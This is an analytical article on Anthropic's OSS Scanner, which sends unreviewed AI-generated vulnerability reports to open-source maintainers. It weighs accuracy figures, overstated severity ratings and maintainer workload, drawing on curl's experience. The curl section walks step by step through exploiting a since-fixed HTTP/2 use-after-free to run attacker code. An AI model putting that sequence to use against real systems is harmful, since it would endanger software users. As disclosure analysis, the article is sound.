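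Stenberg's experience at curl was different. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk two days before the launch, Stenberg (2026) wrote that understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability takes "hours to days per issue". He added that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

Better reports take longer to check because bad ones can contain obvious errors. Stenberg's example of AI slop described a function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. A maintainer can reject such a report after searching the code or trying the reproducer. When the crash is real, the maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could cause it and gain anything by doing so. The report is least likely to help with this step because, according to the slides, AI is great at finding bugs but "still weak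 at understanding security context".

Arapov and Stenberg may both be right, because they were describing different reports. Arapov was talking about reports with a real exploit, and Stenberg about everything that curl receives. A reproducer helps most when a flaw is serious and its effect is obvious. It helps much less with a borderline flaw, where people may agree that the software misbehaves but disagree about whether it matters. Enrolled projects can expect many reports of borderline flaws.

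If curl's experience is typical, confirming a flaw takes longer than fixing it, so moving the checking to maintainers gives them the larger part of the work. The slides covered reports from many sources, though, and Stenberg complained that those reports rarely contained fixes. OSS Scanner's reports include a proposed patch where possible, which may save some time if the patch is good.

### Whether maintainers have agreed to the work

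KIberblick acknowledges that enrolling in OSS Scanner is optional, which is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic is imposing work on volunteers. Maintainers know their own schedules better than Anthropic does, and some would rather sort through 50 reports now than wait months for five. When the first bundle reached curl, Stenberg said 45 claimed vulnerabilities were a lot to receive at once, but added that "we did ask them to do this".

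Refusing might not have saved curl much work either. Stenberg thought that other people with capable models would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. This is a guess, but the duplicate reports sent to the Linux kernel make it plausible. One bundle from a known sender may be easier to handle than separate reports of the same flaws from a dozen strangers. On this view, much of the work comes from the spread of capable models, and OSS Scanner mainly changes when that work arrives.

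Maintainers may still misjudge what they are agreeing to. In the newsletter *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) explained that joining had seemed useful because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. A person at Anthropic had reported that HTTP/2 flaw, and it was a poor guide to the automated bundle, which contained no findings rated high or critical. On 18 November, Stenberg wrote that it seemed reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

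A project can leave at any time, but it can't learn from its own experience that the service is a bad fit until it has checked at least some reports. Anthropic could reduce this problem by sending a small trial batch first or by letting projects choose a minimum severity. Maintainers can already give the scanner guidance on how to rate severity, but that is different from asking it to withhold reports below a certain rating.

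### Whether the reviewed route remains a real alternative

Anthropic also replies that it is keeping the reviewed route, so a project that does not enrol can still receive checked reports. The dashboard's public ledger supports this. On 2 November, nine of the ten newest entries displayed there had severity ratings from both a security firm and Claude. All nine were dated 31 October, more than three weeks after OSS Scanner launched.

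However, the firms were working slowly. At the launch, after six months of scanning, Anthropic reported that they had reviewed roughly 6,000 findings. By 2 November the total was 6,376. One slow month does not show that OSS Scanner drew money or attention away from human review, and the slowdown could have many ordinary explanations. But if it lasts, projects will have to choose between unreviewed reports now and reviewed reports much later, which is a worse choice than the one Anthropic describes.

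### What an independent audit would add

Implicator's point about an audit would matter less if enrolled projects could rely on someone else's check. Anthropic's main evidence is a test by the penetration testers who normally check its reports. KIberblick objects that the testers work on Anthropic's behalf, examined an early version of the scanner, and looked only at findings rated high or critical. Being paid by Anthropic does not make their judgements wrong, since their ordinary job is to reject bad findings. The narrow sample is a more serious limitation for a project that will receive mostly minor findings.

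Outsiders can already check some of Anthropic's record-keeping. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. Even a small change to the details would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches the original entry. Withdrawn findings stay on the list, which allowed VulnCheck to count 245 of them in September and 419 by 2 November.

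None of this shows whether a finding was correct, because a false report also has a valid hash. The published totals also combine OSS Scanner with the rest of the programme, so they can't replace an audit of the unreviewed reports.

Maintainers' verdicts are more useful, and curl's are public. Curl's verdicts are independent of Anthropic, but they cover one heavily scrutinised project with its own rules about what counts as a vulnerability. VulnCheck cited them as a reason to doubt Anthropic's true positive rate while curl's team was still assessing the reports. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic's rate can include real flaws that a project doesn't treat as vulnerabilities.

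A proper audit would take a random sample of recent findings from many enrolled projects, across all severities, and compare independent reviewers' judgements with the maintainers'. It should also record how long each check took, since even accurate reports can take a long time to assess.

### Who benefits from the faster route

KIberblick's most distinctive criticism is that OSS Scanner helps the projects that need it least. Anthropic writes in its FAQ that it built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. KIberblick names PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl as examples, and contrasts them with a library that two people maintain after work and many other projects depend on. That library stays on the slower route, where its findings wait until someone at Anthropic has time for them.

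This is a serious objection because Anthropic's eligibility criteria favour important projects, and some important projects have maintainers with no time to spare. Such a project may meet the criteria but should stay out, according to Anthropic's advice about workload. Serious flaws plausibly survive longest in these projects.

Overstretched maintainers can still apply despite this advice if their project is important enough, since Anthropic does not list spare time among its factors for accepting a project. They may even feel encouraged to, because Anthropic tells eligible projects in the same part of the FAQ that signing up has little downside. For a team already behind on confirmed vulnerabilities, that assurance is bad advice, and the warning that follows it is much better.

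#### Enrolment so far

Maintainers showed interest quickly. By 9 October, the day after the launch, the service's GitHub repository had 116 pull requests. A day later, KIberblick found nine enrolled projects listed there. The difference doesn't show how many applications Anthropic rejected, because Anthropic checks applicants by hand and had had only two days.

The nine projects were a varied group:

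- Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin
- Botan and NSS, two cryptography libraries
- libheif, a library for reading and writing images
- NestJS, a framework for building web services
- Homebrew, which installs software on Macs
- nvm, which lets developers switch between versions of Node.js
- Nuclei and ZMap, two scanning tools.

The nine projects on this list only partly fit KIberblick's description. All are established, but not all have large teams, and nvm, for example, has long had a single maintainer. Still, one careful person with few open reports may cope better than a larger team with hundreds. Some applicants also probably knew what Anthropic's reports were like, because the dashboard lists high-severity flaws that Anthropic's models found in both Botan and NSS.

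The latest sign of demand is curl's enrolment request from late October, which was number 1191 in the repository. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues (posts reporting problems or asking questions) in a single sequence, so there had been at most 1,191 of the two combined. Some may have been questions, corrections or rejected applications, so the number of enrolled projects could be far lower. Even so, activity appears to have kept growing well after launch day.

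High demand is some evidence that maintainers consider the service worth their time. But applicants are likely to be those with time to read the announcement and prepare a Dockerfile, so demand is little evidence about the maintainers KIberblick is worried about. Better evidence would be how many enrolled projects remain active after their first bundle, and how many of them have only one or two maintainers.

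#### Neglecting weak projects or sparing them

There is a good case for not sending unreviewed reports to overstretched projects. If two volunteers can't keep up with confirmed serious flaws, another 45 reports of possible flaws, mostly minor, could make it harder to find the one that matters. With reviewed reports, Anthropic at least takes account of how many a project already has.

Holding back a report leaves the flaw open to attack, and maintainers who don't know about it can't ask for help or put other work aside to fix it. Anthropic could privately tell maintainers how many findings are waiting and how severe they seem, without sending every report at once. Maintainers would then have more say in whether reports are held back.

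OSS Scanner need not make these projects worse off. It could even help them if well-staffed projects take their findings directly and the security firms spend the time saved on everyone else. But Anthropic may still ask the firms to confirm findings that enrolled projects have already received, which would use up some of that time. A commitment to prioritize important projects with few maintainers would answer much of KIberblick's objection.

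Overstretched projects probably need more of the work done for them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot where GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 17 per project. Heavy filtering may discard some real flaws, but a team that can't deal with thousands of findings would not have fixed most of those flaws anyway.

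Finders can also help with the fixes. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports entirely positive experiences with Aisle, a security company whose AI-assisted work on curl led to 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year. Stenberg credited the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings, and Aisle's employees had also contributed several dozen code changes to curl. This suggests that maintainers can welcome many AI findings when the people sending them share the work. However, such help takes a lot of skilled people's time, and Anthropic's programme had reported flaws to 680 projects by 2 November.

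## How often the reports are right

Published accuracy figures for Claude's vulnerability reports range from 7% to 99%, mostly because they measure different things. A report may describe a real flaw but exaggerate its severity. The project's maintainers may already know about the flaw, consider it outside their threat model, or fix it without requesting a CVE.

### The test before launch

The penetration testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects for Anthropic, all produced by an early version of OSS Scanner. Pogorelec reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

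Of the 97 findings, 96 (99%) described a real flaw, and 85 (88%) described a real flaw that was also new. A maintainer who recognises a duplicate may be able to close it faster than a false report, but the duplicate doesn't lead to a new fix.

With only 97 findings, chance could have moved these rates by several points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 93% for the share of findings that were first-time, and 94% to almost 100% for the share that were real. Both ranges assume that the testers examined a random sample and that the findings were independent.

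The second assumption is doubtful because the scanner can repeat the same mistake in several reports if it misunderstands what a project defends against. The test covered about two findings per project. In the extreme case that findings from the same project are always right or wrong together, the test would contain only about 48 independent results, and the range around 88% would widen to roughly 75% to 94%.

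The test also leaves open how many of the 85 findings deserved their high or critical rating.

### What wolfSSL counted

Maintainers can judge some things better than outside testers, including whether a flaw matters in their project. KIberblick quotes Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, a cryptography library, as saying that 72 of the 74 reports the project received were valid (97%) and that five became CVEs (7%).

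The 67 valid reports that didn't receive CVEs may still be useful. A project may not want a CVE for an ordinary bug or a flaw in unreleased code. Without a breakdown, it is hard to tell how many of the 67 were minor vulnerabilities and how many had no security impact.

The 74 reports are probably only part of what Anthropic has sent to wolfSSL, because Anthropic's dashboard lists 13 CVEs for the project. Anthropic chose to publish this statement, as it did those from OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. The statement is good evidence that the reports can be very accurate for a cryptography library with professional developers, but weaker evidence about the average project.

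### The 94.2% rate

The largest sample comes from Anthropic's wider disclosure programme, not from OSS Scanner alone. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, a true positive rate of 94.2%. Most of the reviews took place before OSS Scanner launched.

The rate, as Anthropic (2026) defines it, includes duplicates and flaws that a project won't fix. The company says on its dashboard that this is because the firms give their verdicts before it learns whether the maintainers agree. It acknowledges that some verdicts may be wrong and calls the rate "one proxy for impact". It considers the number of patches more reliable, though it grows slowly.

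The share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed has risen over time. By May, they had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Subtracting those figures from the November totals leaves 4,476 findings reviewed since then, of which the firms confirmed 4,283, or 95.7%.

VulnCheck found this rise odd because the numbers of duplicate and withdrawn findings were also growing. The duplicates don't contradict it, since Anthropic counts them as true positives. Withdrawn findings are a better reason for doubt, although Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and publishes a new hash. Even if all 419 withdrawn findings had been among the confirmed ones and were false, the rate would still be about 88%. VulnCheck's criticism therefore doesn't show that most of the findings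 are wrong, but because the 94.2% rate includes duplicates, it is a poor guide to how many new flaws a project will learn about.

The rate may not apply to the findings nobody has reviewed. Echo, a software supply chain company, warned that the 1,900 findings reviewed by May were probably not a random selection and may have been the best candidates. The firms still give priority to high and critical findings. If the remaining 31,590 candidates are harder to judge or less well supported, a smaller share of them will be real.

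Anthropic expects a rate above 90% for OSS Scanner, though KIberblick points out that this is an expectation, not a measurement. At exactly 90%, a bundle of 45 reports would contain four or five false ones on average. If Anthropic defines the rate as it does on its dashboard, the other 40 or so could still include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

### How the standard changes the rate

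The same set of reports can look excellent or poor depending on what counts as right.

| Reports | Standard | Number that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 97 findings in the pre-launch test | Real flaw | 96 (99%) |
| | Real and not a duplicate | 85 (88%) |
| 74 reports to wolfSSL | Valid | 72 (97%) |
| | Received a CVE | 5 (7%) |
| 1,752 findings rated high or critical and reviewed by May 2026 | Real flaw | 1,587 (91%) |
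| | Real, and high or critical after review | 1,094 (62%) |

The last two rows come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, confirmed 1,587 flaws but rated 493 of them, almost a third, below high severity. A maintainer who dealt with every high or critical report first would have spent part of the effort on less urgent flaws and the 165 false reports.

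Anthropic doesn't publish a separate rate for flaws within a project's threat model. Curl's maintainers found real problems in 41 of their 45 reports but accepted only five as vulnerabilities, which suggests that this rate could be much lower than the rate for real flaws.

Which of these standards to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to improve a program's code may find any real bug useful. A security team deciding whether to ask a volunteer to work over the weekend needs to know that the flaw is new, serious and within the threat model. Anthropic's headline rates are more useful for improving code than for making that decision.

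### Inflated severity and misread threat models

Echo also compared Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings with later ratings for 27 flaws that had received CVEs. The later ratings came from the maintainers and from independent scoring under CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. According to Help Net Security, the ratings differed for 14 flaws, and the model overstated the severity of 13 of those. Only one of the eight flaws it rated critical kept that rating.

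One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. The model rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control tasks across namespaces, which separate the server's users from one another. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, a low rating. The attacker would first need a namespace with a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only tasks they already knew about.

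A similar case involved a flaw in MinIO, a data storage program. The model rated it critical, human reviewers at an outside firm lowered the rating to high, and the maintainers settled on medium. An attacker would already need a root credential for the whole storage cluster, and would gain only the ability to read data.

These examples fit Stenberg's complaint that AI understands security context poorly. The code may show what happens when someone calls a function, but not who normally holds the credential needed to call it. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they aren't neutral judges, because a lower rating can make their project look safer.

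The comparison covers only 27 published flaws, so the exact proportions may not hold for other findings. It also reveals little about underrated flaws, because Claude rated none of the 27 low and only four medium. A maintainer can't correct for the bias by moving every rating down a level, because the security firms have raised some of Claude's medium and low ratings.

Maintainers have complained to Anthropic about inflated severity, according to KIberblick, and the scanner has also misread a project's threat model. An AI-written report to Browser Use, software that lets AI models operate a web browser, shows the effect of such a misreading. The report, made with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, described how an attacker could make the program fetch data from an address of their choice. But a reply pointed out that the address was fixed in the code, so an attacker couldn't change it.

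Some false positives come from reading too little of the program. A function may look dangerous because the check that makes it safe is several calls away. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false positives by cause and found that this kind of missing context was a major cause. Traditional analysis tools had the same problem because they also limit how far they follow the code, to keep the work manageable.

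#### Whether guidance and cross-checking help

A written security policy can prevent some of these mistakes. *not a security issue* (2026) describes an AI scan of curl that had access to the project's policy. The scanner dismissed a small memory leak because the policy excluded such leaks, and the scan produced less noise than comparable scans of projects without a written policy. This is one informal comparison, but it supports Anthropic's decision to let maintainers give the scanner guidance.

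Cross-checking by other AI agents is less reassuring. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the findings, unanimously endorsed a report of a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions and watching how the software responds. A single practical test showed that OpenSSL did not behave that way.

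Running a reproducer should expose an error like this one, but not the mistakes in the Temporal and MinIO reports, because in those cases the software did misbehave and the dispute was about what an attacker would need beforehand.

### Independent measurements

The largest independent study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers bugs of every kind, not just vulnerabilities. It uses 120,918 public bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 with the Linux kernel and 100 popular GitHub projects chosen at random. A language model labelled the reports and the maintainers' replies, a second model repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements.

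AI had discovered the bug in 396 of these reports, nearly all from 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 101, rejected 48 and given no clear verdict on the other 247. The confirmed reports were 26% of the 396, or 68% of those with a verdict. If maintainers confirmed every undecided report, the confirmed share of the 396 would rise to 88%.

The undecided reports can't simply count as false. Of the 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no follow-up comments. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers had little reason to investigate a possible bug that no user had encountered, especially when nobody was available to answer questions about it. The security firms in Anthropic's programme, by contrast, have been hired to reach verdicts. To be comparable, a rate for OSS Scanner would have to come with the number of reports that maintainers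 never judged.

Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between AI-discovered reports and others when they compared decided reports from the same project and quarter. Maintainers confirmed about 51% of the decided reports with no known AI involvement. But rejected AI-discovered reports were about 14 percentage points more likely than other rejected reports to contain incorrect technical claims.

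The study is only a rough guide to OSS Scanner. The reports in the study came from many people, who used different models and took varying amounts of care, and projects usually receive serious security reports in private. Anthropic uses its strongest models and includes a reproducer with each report, which should make its findings better than average. But reproducers can be wrong too. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that were explicitly AI-generated (24%), compared with 5% of the others. With only 34 examples, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

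Accuracy also seems to be improving. Among reports that involved AI in any way and received a clear verdict, the confirmed share rose by about five percentage points per quarter, after adjusting for differences between projects and in how people used AI. But the share without a clear verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so the improvement applies to a shrinking share of reports.

Human checking before submission may raise accuracy further. Liu and colleagues used AI and fuzzing to find 53 bugs of their own, then had people rerun the reproducers and check that each test used the software as documented. Maintainers confirmed 37 and rejected two, with 14 still undecided. The confirmation rate among decided reports was 95%, compared with 68% for AI-discovered reports in the main study. Some of the difference probably comes from the fuzzing, because a crash is easier to confirm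 than a bug suspected from reading code.

Another comparison is the GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran described. Seven researchers checked the findings by hand and spent about two days on each project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws reported. A fix is good evidence that the maintainers accepted a finding, but they may not have dealt with the other 44 yet, so the pilot doesn't provide a false positive rate.

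### What the tests leave out

#### Minor findings and later scans

The pre-launch test left out medium- and low-severity findings. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that the curl team could quickly assess over 90% of submissions in recent years as below high severity. Minor flaws are the easiest to dispute, so reports of them are likely to be less accurate by any standard stricter than whether the bug is real.

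A test of an early version may also become less relevant as Anthropic changes the scanner, since better models could make fewer mistakes. But accuracy could fall on later scans even if the scanner stays just as good, because the maintainers will have fixed many of the flaws it found first. For example, if each scan produces five false findings and the first also finds 45 real flaws, 90% of the first scan's reports are right. If a later scan finds only five new flaws, that share drops to 50%. Feedback could prevent this if it stops the scanner from repeating false findings, but a single test before launch can't show whether it does.

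#### Patches

A correct report can still come with a bad patch. KIberblick notes that Anthropic's terms warn of patches "that are incomplete or that impair or break functionality". None of the accuracy rates for OSS Scanner or the wider programme measures patch quality, so a maintainer can't assume that a patch is 90% likely to be right just because the report is.

Liu and colleagues found 83 explicitly AI-generated fixes in the bug reports they studied. Maintainers rejected 54% of them and 50% of other proposed fixes, a difference that could be due to chance. Maintainers used 17% of the AI fixes and 21% of the others. Many human suggestions also fail, so AI patches need careful checking even if they are no worse than human ones. Stenberg wrote that some of the scanner's patches for curl were almost exactly right, but that people more often had to write the fix.

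#### Missed flaws

All these rates describe the reports a scanner sends, not the flaws it misses. A scanner that reports only its most obvious findings could be right every time and still miss most of the flaws in a program.

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes Aisle's subsequent scan of curl. By the next day Stenberg had counted 29 reports from Aisle, and the company's work led to six CVEs. Fort was writing for Aisle, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Stenberg posted about the empty results before Aisle's success.

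Anthropic's later work also supports this, since OSS Scanner found the serious HTTP/2 flaw in curl that autumn. An empty or very short list isn't evidence that a maintainer's project is secure, however accurate the scanner's reports have been.

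## What happened when curl enrolled

Stenberg's post of 18 November 2026 about curl is the most detailed public account from a project enrolled in OSS Scanner. The maintainers found that almost everything the scanner reported was a real problem, but most of it had no bearing on security. By then the security team had been handling a heavy load of AI-assisted reports for months and had recently begun to raise its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, both of which affected how it received Anthropic's findings.

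### The empty list in August

In May 2026, Stenberg announced that Claude Mythos had found one vulnerability in curl. A month later, Aisle (2026) wrote that the announcement had led to a flood of reports and eventually to a release with 18 CVEs, the most in curl's history at the time.

On 23 August, after curl's July break from reports, Stenberg wrote in the newsletter *Daniel's week* that few were now arriving and that the team had confirmed no new vulnerabilities in the past week. The next day, he posted that three tools (Mythos, OpenAI's Codex Security and Zeropath) had produced no further findings.

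Aisle scanned the code right afterwards, and six of its findings became CVEs, all rated low severity. Fort calls the result "six to zero" and argues that the system built around a model can matter more than the model. Aisle sells such a system, but curl's maintainers decided which reports deserved a CVE. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases, replied to Stenberg that Linux was seeing the same pattern.

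The score is a poor measure, partly because it leaves out anything Mythos had found earlier, such as the vulnerability from May. Fort also counts the six among Aisle's first 29 reports. But three of the six reached curl on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had counted 29, so six in 29 is not a usable accuracy rate.

The count of six was also early. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 5 September that the curl team had stopped assessing reports a few days before its 2 September release, and that most of the reports still waiting came from Aisle. By 14 October, a single Aisle audit had produced 24 CVEs, 18 of which were published that day, according to the title of an Aisle post that Stenberg links to. Most of those flaws were probably already in the code when Mythos found nothing, so Mythos may have missed around two dozen.

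One reason is that curl has so many options and protocols that no scan can try every combination. Three of Aisle's first six CVEs, for instance, involve curl's use of a particular encryption library, OpenSSL or wolfSSL. A model's findings depend partly on where its tools and instructions direct it and how long it searches.

### The serious flaw that came before enrolment

Aisle's search was also incomplete. Its engineers had been examining curl for about a year when Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the HTTP/2 flaw on 15 September. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, three weeks after Mythos had found nothing. The scanner may search more thoroughly than whatever setup was used in August.

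The flaw concerns the record that curl keeps in memory for each transfer. The attack works as follows:

1. During an upload, the malicious server tells curl to pause, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
2. The program using curl frees the record, but curl keeps a pointer to it, meaning the address where the record used to be.
3. While shutting down, curl follows the old pointer and sends the server a request that reveals some of its internal memory addresses. The attacker needs these because modern operating systems randomise where programs keep things in memory.
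4. curl downloads the server's response into the memory that held the record. The response overwrites the address of a function that curl is about to run, and curl runs the attacker's code instead.

Only about 23 bytes of the attacker's data fit in that space, one of several reasons the team thought a successful attack was unlikely.

The curl team confirmed the HTTP/2 flaw within hours. Stenberg called the report and its reproducer "awesome". The reproducer was a complete Docker image, so anyone could run the attack in a container. The October release that fixed the flaw came with 24 CVEs, two more than Stenberg had announced a week earlier. The HTTP/2 flaw was OSS Scanner's best result for curl, and the project enrolled because of it.

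### Ten reports a day

In late May, curl's developers estimated that the project might publish 55 CVEs in 2026. By 18 September it had published 45, with at least 20 more on the way, according to Stenberg's newsletter that day. The October release brought the total to 69.

On Saturday 17 October, Stenberg set aside time to catch up on vulnerability reports, but about ten new ones a day arrived over that weekend and the following days. Sorting them took most of the week, Stenberg wrote on 24 October. The rate, which did not last, was about twenty times the three or four a week that curl had received in September 2025. The security team had just lost a member and was down to six people, who are not paid for the role, according to *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026).

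On 20 October, the project announced that it would handle most vulnerability reports in public. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a low- or medium-severity flaw has had to report it on curl's public GitHub issue tracker. Only reports of high or critical flaws stay private. Stenberg attributed the change entirely to an "avalanche" of reports that had overloaded all the key maintainers, and called the change part of a survival strategy.

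Stenberg acknowledged each report would take as much work as before, but he hoped more people would share the work. Outsiders can help judge whether a claim is true, work out when a flaw entered the code, and check the fix. Researchers had already been running curl's newly announced fixes through AI models to look for similar mistakes. If they can see a fix earlier, they may find those mistakes before the release instead of after.

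The drawback is that attackers can read the tracker too. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) distinguishes "public" from "published" information. A flaw and its fix are public as soon as they appear in curl's repositories. The project publishes the flaw to the CVE database only when it releases a version with the fix, perhaps several weeks later, and most security tools get their information from that database. Attackers who follow the tracker can therefore learn of a flaw before most users do. Stenberg called this unfortunate but unavoidable, and said it is why the project keeps the more serious flaws private.

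Someone could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg considered this unlikely because finders almost never understate a problem. His reasoning applies less well to OSS Scanner's findings, since Claude has sometimes underrated serious flaws. None of the findings in curl's first bundle turned out to be that serious, but the policy depends on someone noticing an underrated flaw before it goes into the tracker.

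#### Why curl doesn't ignore AI reports

Many people opposed to AI had told Stenberg to ignore the "slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied on 22 October that this was impossible because the reports were now typically correct. Ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI had found it would leave curl's users exposed. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl and are contractually required to provide secure releases.

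Ignoring AI reports would also have meant ignoring nearly every vulnerability report curl received. Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds received in the preceding months had involved AI to some extent.

The team had considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, whoever found them. But the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refused to issue a CVE for a genuine vulnerability, another organisation would issue one. The team can still decide that a bug is not a vulnerability, and Stenberg intended to do this more often when a flaw did not hurt users or existing applications.

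Stenberg described two kinds of such flaws. Some appear only when a program combines curl's options in an unlikely sequence. Others cause a failure every time, so a developer would notice immediately. Models find many flaws of both kinds because they can try a huge number of combinations. The curl team had already decided to be stricter when Anthropic's bundle arrived two weeks later.

### How the team sorted the 45 findings

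Max Dymond, who enrolled curl, does much of the project's fuzzing and deals with what OSS-Fuzz finds, so Dymond already knew how a service like this works.

curl's vulnerability disclosure policy tells finders not to send reports by email, because the team loses track of them. It also asks finders to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written explanations. OSS Scanner's bundle, sent by email, contained 45 long, AI-written reports. The project had asked for the findings, but Stenberg had to use scripts and a lot of manual work to do the filing that finders usually do themselves.

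By 14 November, nine days after the email, the team had confirmed five vulnerabilities and classed nearly all the rest as ordinary bugs. By 18 November it had reached an initial verdict on every finding:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

One of the five vulnerabilities was the only finding the scanner had rated medium. The team lowered it to low, the rating curl's policy gives to flaws that are "truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger".

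Only one of the 45 findings was completely wrong. It described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and the change it recommended would have created the vulnerability it reported. The team caught the error, but a hurried maintainer who trusted the report could have made the software less secure by following it.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". A comparison with curl's other reports supports both points. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl had turned out to be ordinary bugs. If April's confirmation rate of 15 to 16% is typical of the year, then roughly 40% of the reports described no real problem, compared with 9% of those in Anthropic's bundle.

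The bundle's 11% confirmation rate was below curl's average for the year, but the difference means little with so few findings. Two more confirmations would have raised it to April's rate. The 80% share of ordinary bugs is too far above 43% to plausibly be chance. Curl's stricter threshold probably explains some of that gap, but it doesn't affect the total of 41 real problems.

All 41 of those problems needed fixing, but only some of the scanner's patches were nearly ready to use. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November, so the team had dealt with about 30 problems in under two weeks. The team had not yet analysed the 23 findings the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs.

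The five vulnerabilities were minor, but they made up much of what curl confirmed in those weeks. On 24 October, the team had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. By 14 November it had 18, an increase equal to the scanner's five. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November, curl had received just over 50 reports in public since announcing its new policy, and 45 of them came from the scanner's bundle.

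### Real bugs with the wrong label

Aisle had sent curl an even larger batch of bugs in September, with much less disruption. While looking for vulnerabilities, it had found 160 other problems, which it told the team were not vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September, most were genuine, and the team chose which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline.

The curl maintainers could have handled the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's bundle the same way if the scanner had labelled them correctly. It labelled them as vulnerabilities, so the maintainers first had to assess the security impact of each one, and Stenberg wrote that they "worked fiercely" for days to do so. Many were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Fixing them still improves curl, but few needed attention that week.

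Human review might not have corrected the labels. A security firm could well have confirmed many of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, since the curl team had only recently begun to apply a stricter standard. More likely, such low-rated findings would have stayed in the firms' queue, leaving the five vulnerabilities and 36 bugs in the code until someone else reported them. A reviewer would have been most useful for the finding that described the problem backwards, because anyone who knew the code well could have rejected it.

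Curl itself could also address the problem by describing its stricter threshold in its guidance to the scanner. Stenberg's two examples of flaws that curl no longer counts would be a good start, although it may be hard for a model to judge which combinations of options people use.

### The second batch

After the first bundle, reports came at a more manageable rate. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight, and the team confirmed none of them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the public tracker made reports like these easy to handle because they were already in the right place to become ordinary bugs.

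The public tracker also seemed to be attracting people to help fix bugs. The number of issues had grown significantly, which gave newcomers more to work on. Curl had already merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and many of them used AI. Stenberg welcomed the new contributors but was spending more time reviewing their changes. In October, the project had limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of uneven quality.

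In the first week of December, about four weeks after the first bundle, OSS Scanner sent curl another 25 findings, all rated low. Some may be flaws the first scan missed, and others may come from the many changes curl had made since.

The timing was awkward because curl planned to publish 19 CVEs with its 9 December release, bringing the year's total to 88. Stenberg wrote on 5 December that the team had postponed all work on the new findings until after the release. Such a delay is safe only if a project trusts the scanner's low ratings, or at least skims the reports for anything worse.

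The scanner rated the second batch no more serious than the first. In November, Stenberg had raised the possibility of leaving, but the December newsletter mentions no plan to do so.

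## Whether maintainers can check and fix what they receive

When security firms reviewed the reports first, they removed false ones, and their slow pace limited how many reports maintainers received. Projects that enrol in OSS Scanner get reports without that review, so they lose both the filtering and the limit. At curl, only four of the first 45 findings described no real problem, but the other 41 kept the team busy for almost two weeks. The firms' slow pace may therefore have spared maintainers more work than their filtering did.

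### A rough estimate of the work

Suppose a project receives 50 reports, each takes an hour to check, and each real flaw takes another four hours to fix. Actual times vary widely. The table compares a batch in which 30% of the reports are true with one in which 94% are, which is about the share the firms have confirmed in Anthropic's wider programme.

| | 94% true | 30% true |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 47 | 15 |
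| Hours spent checking | 50 | 50 |
| Hours spent fixing | 188 | 60 |
| Total hours | 238 | 110 |
| Hours spent on false reports | 3 | 35 |
| Hours per flaw fixed | 5.1 | 7.3 |

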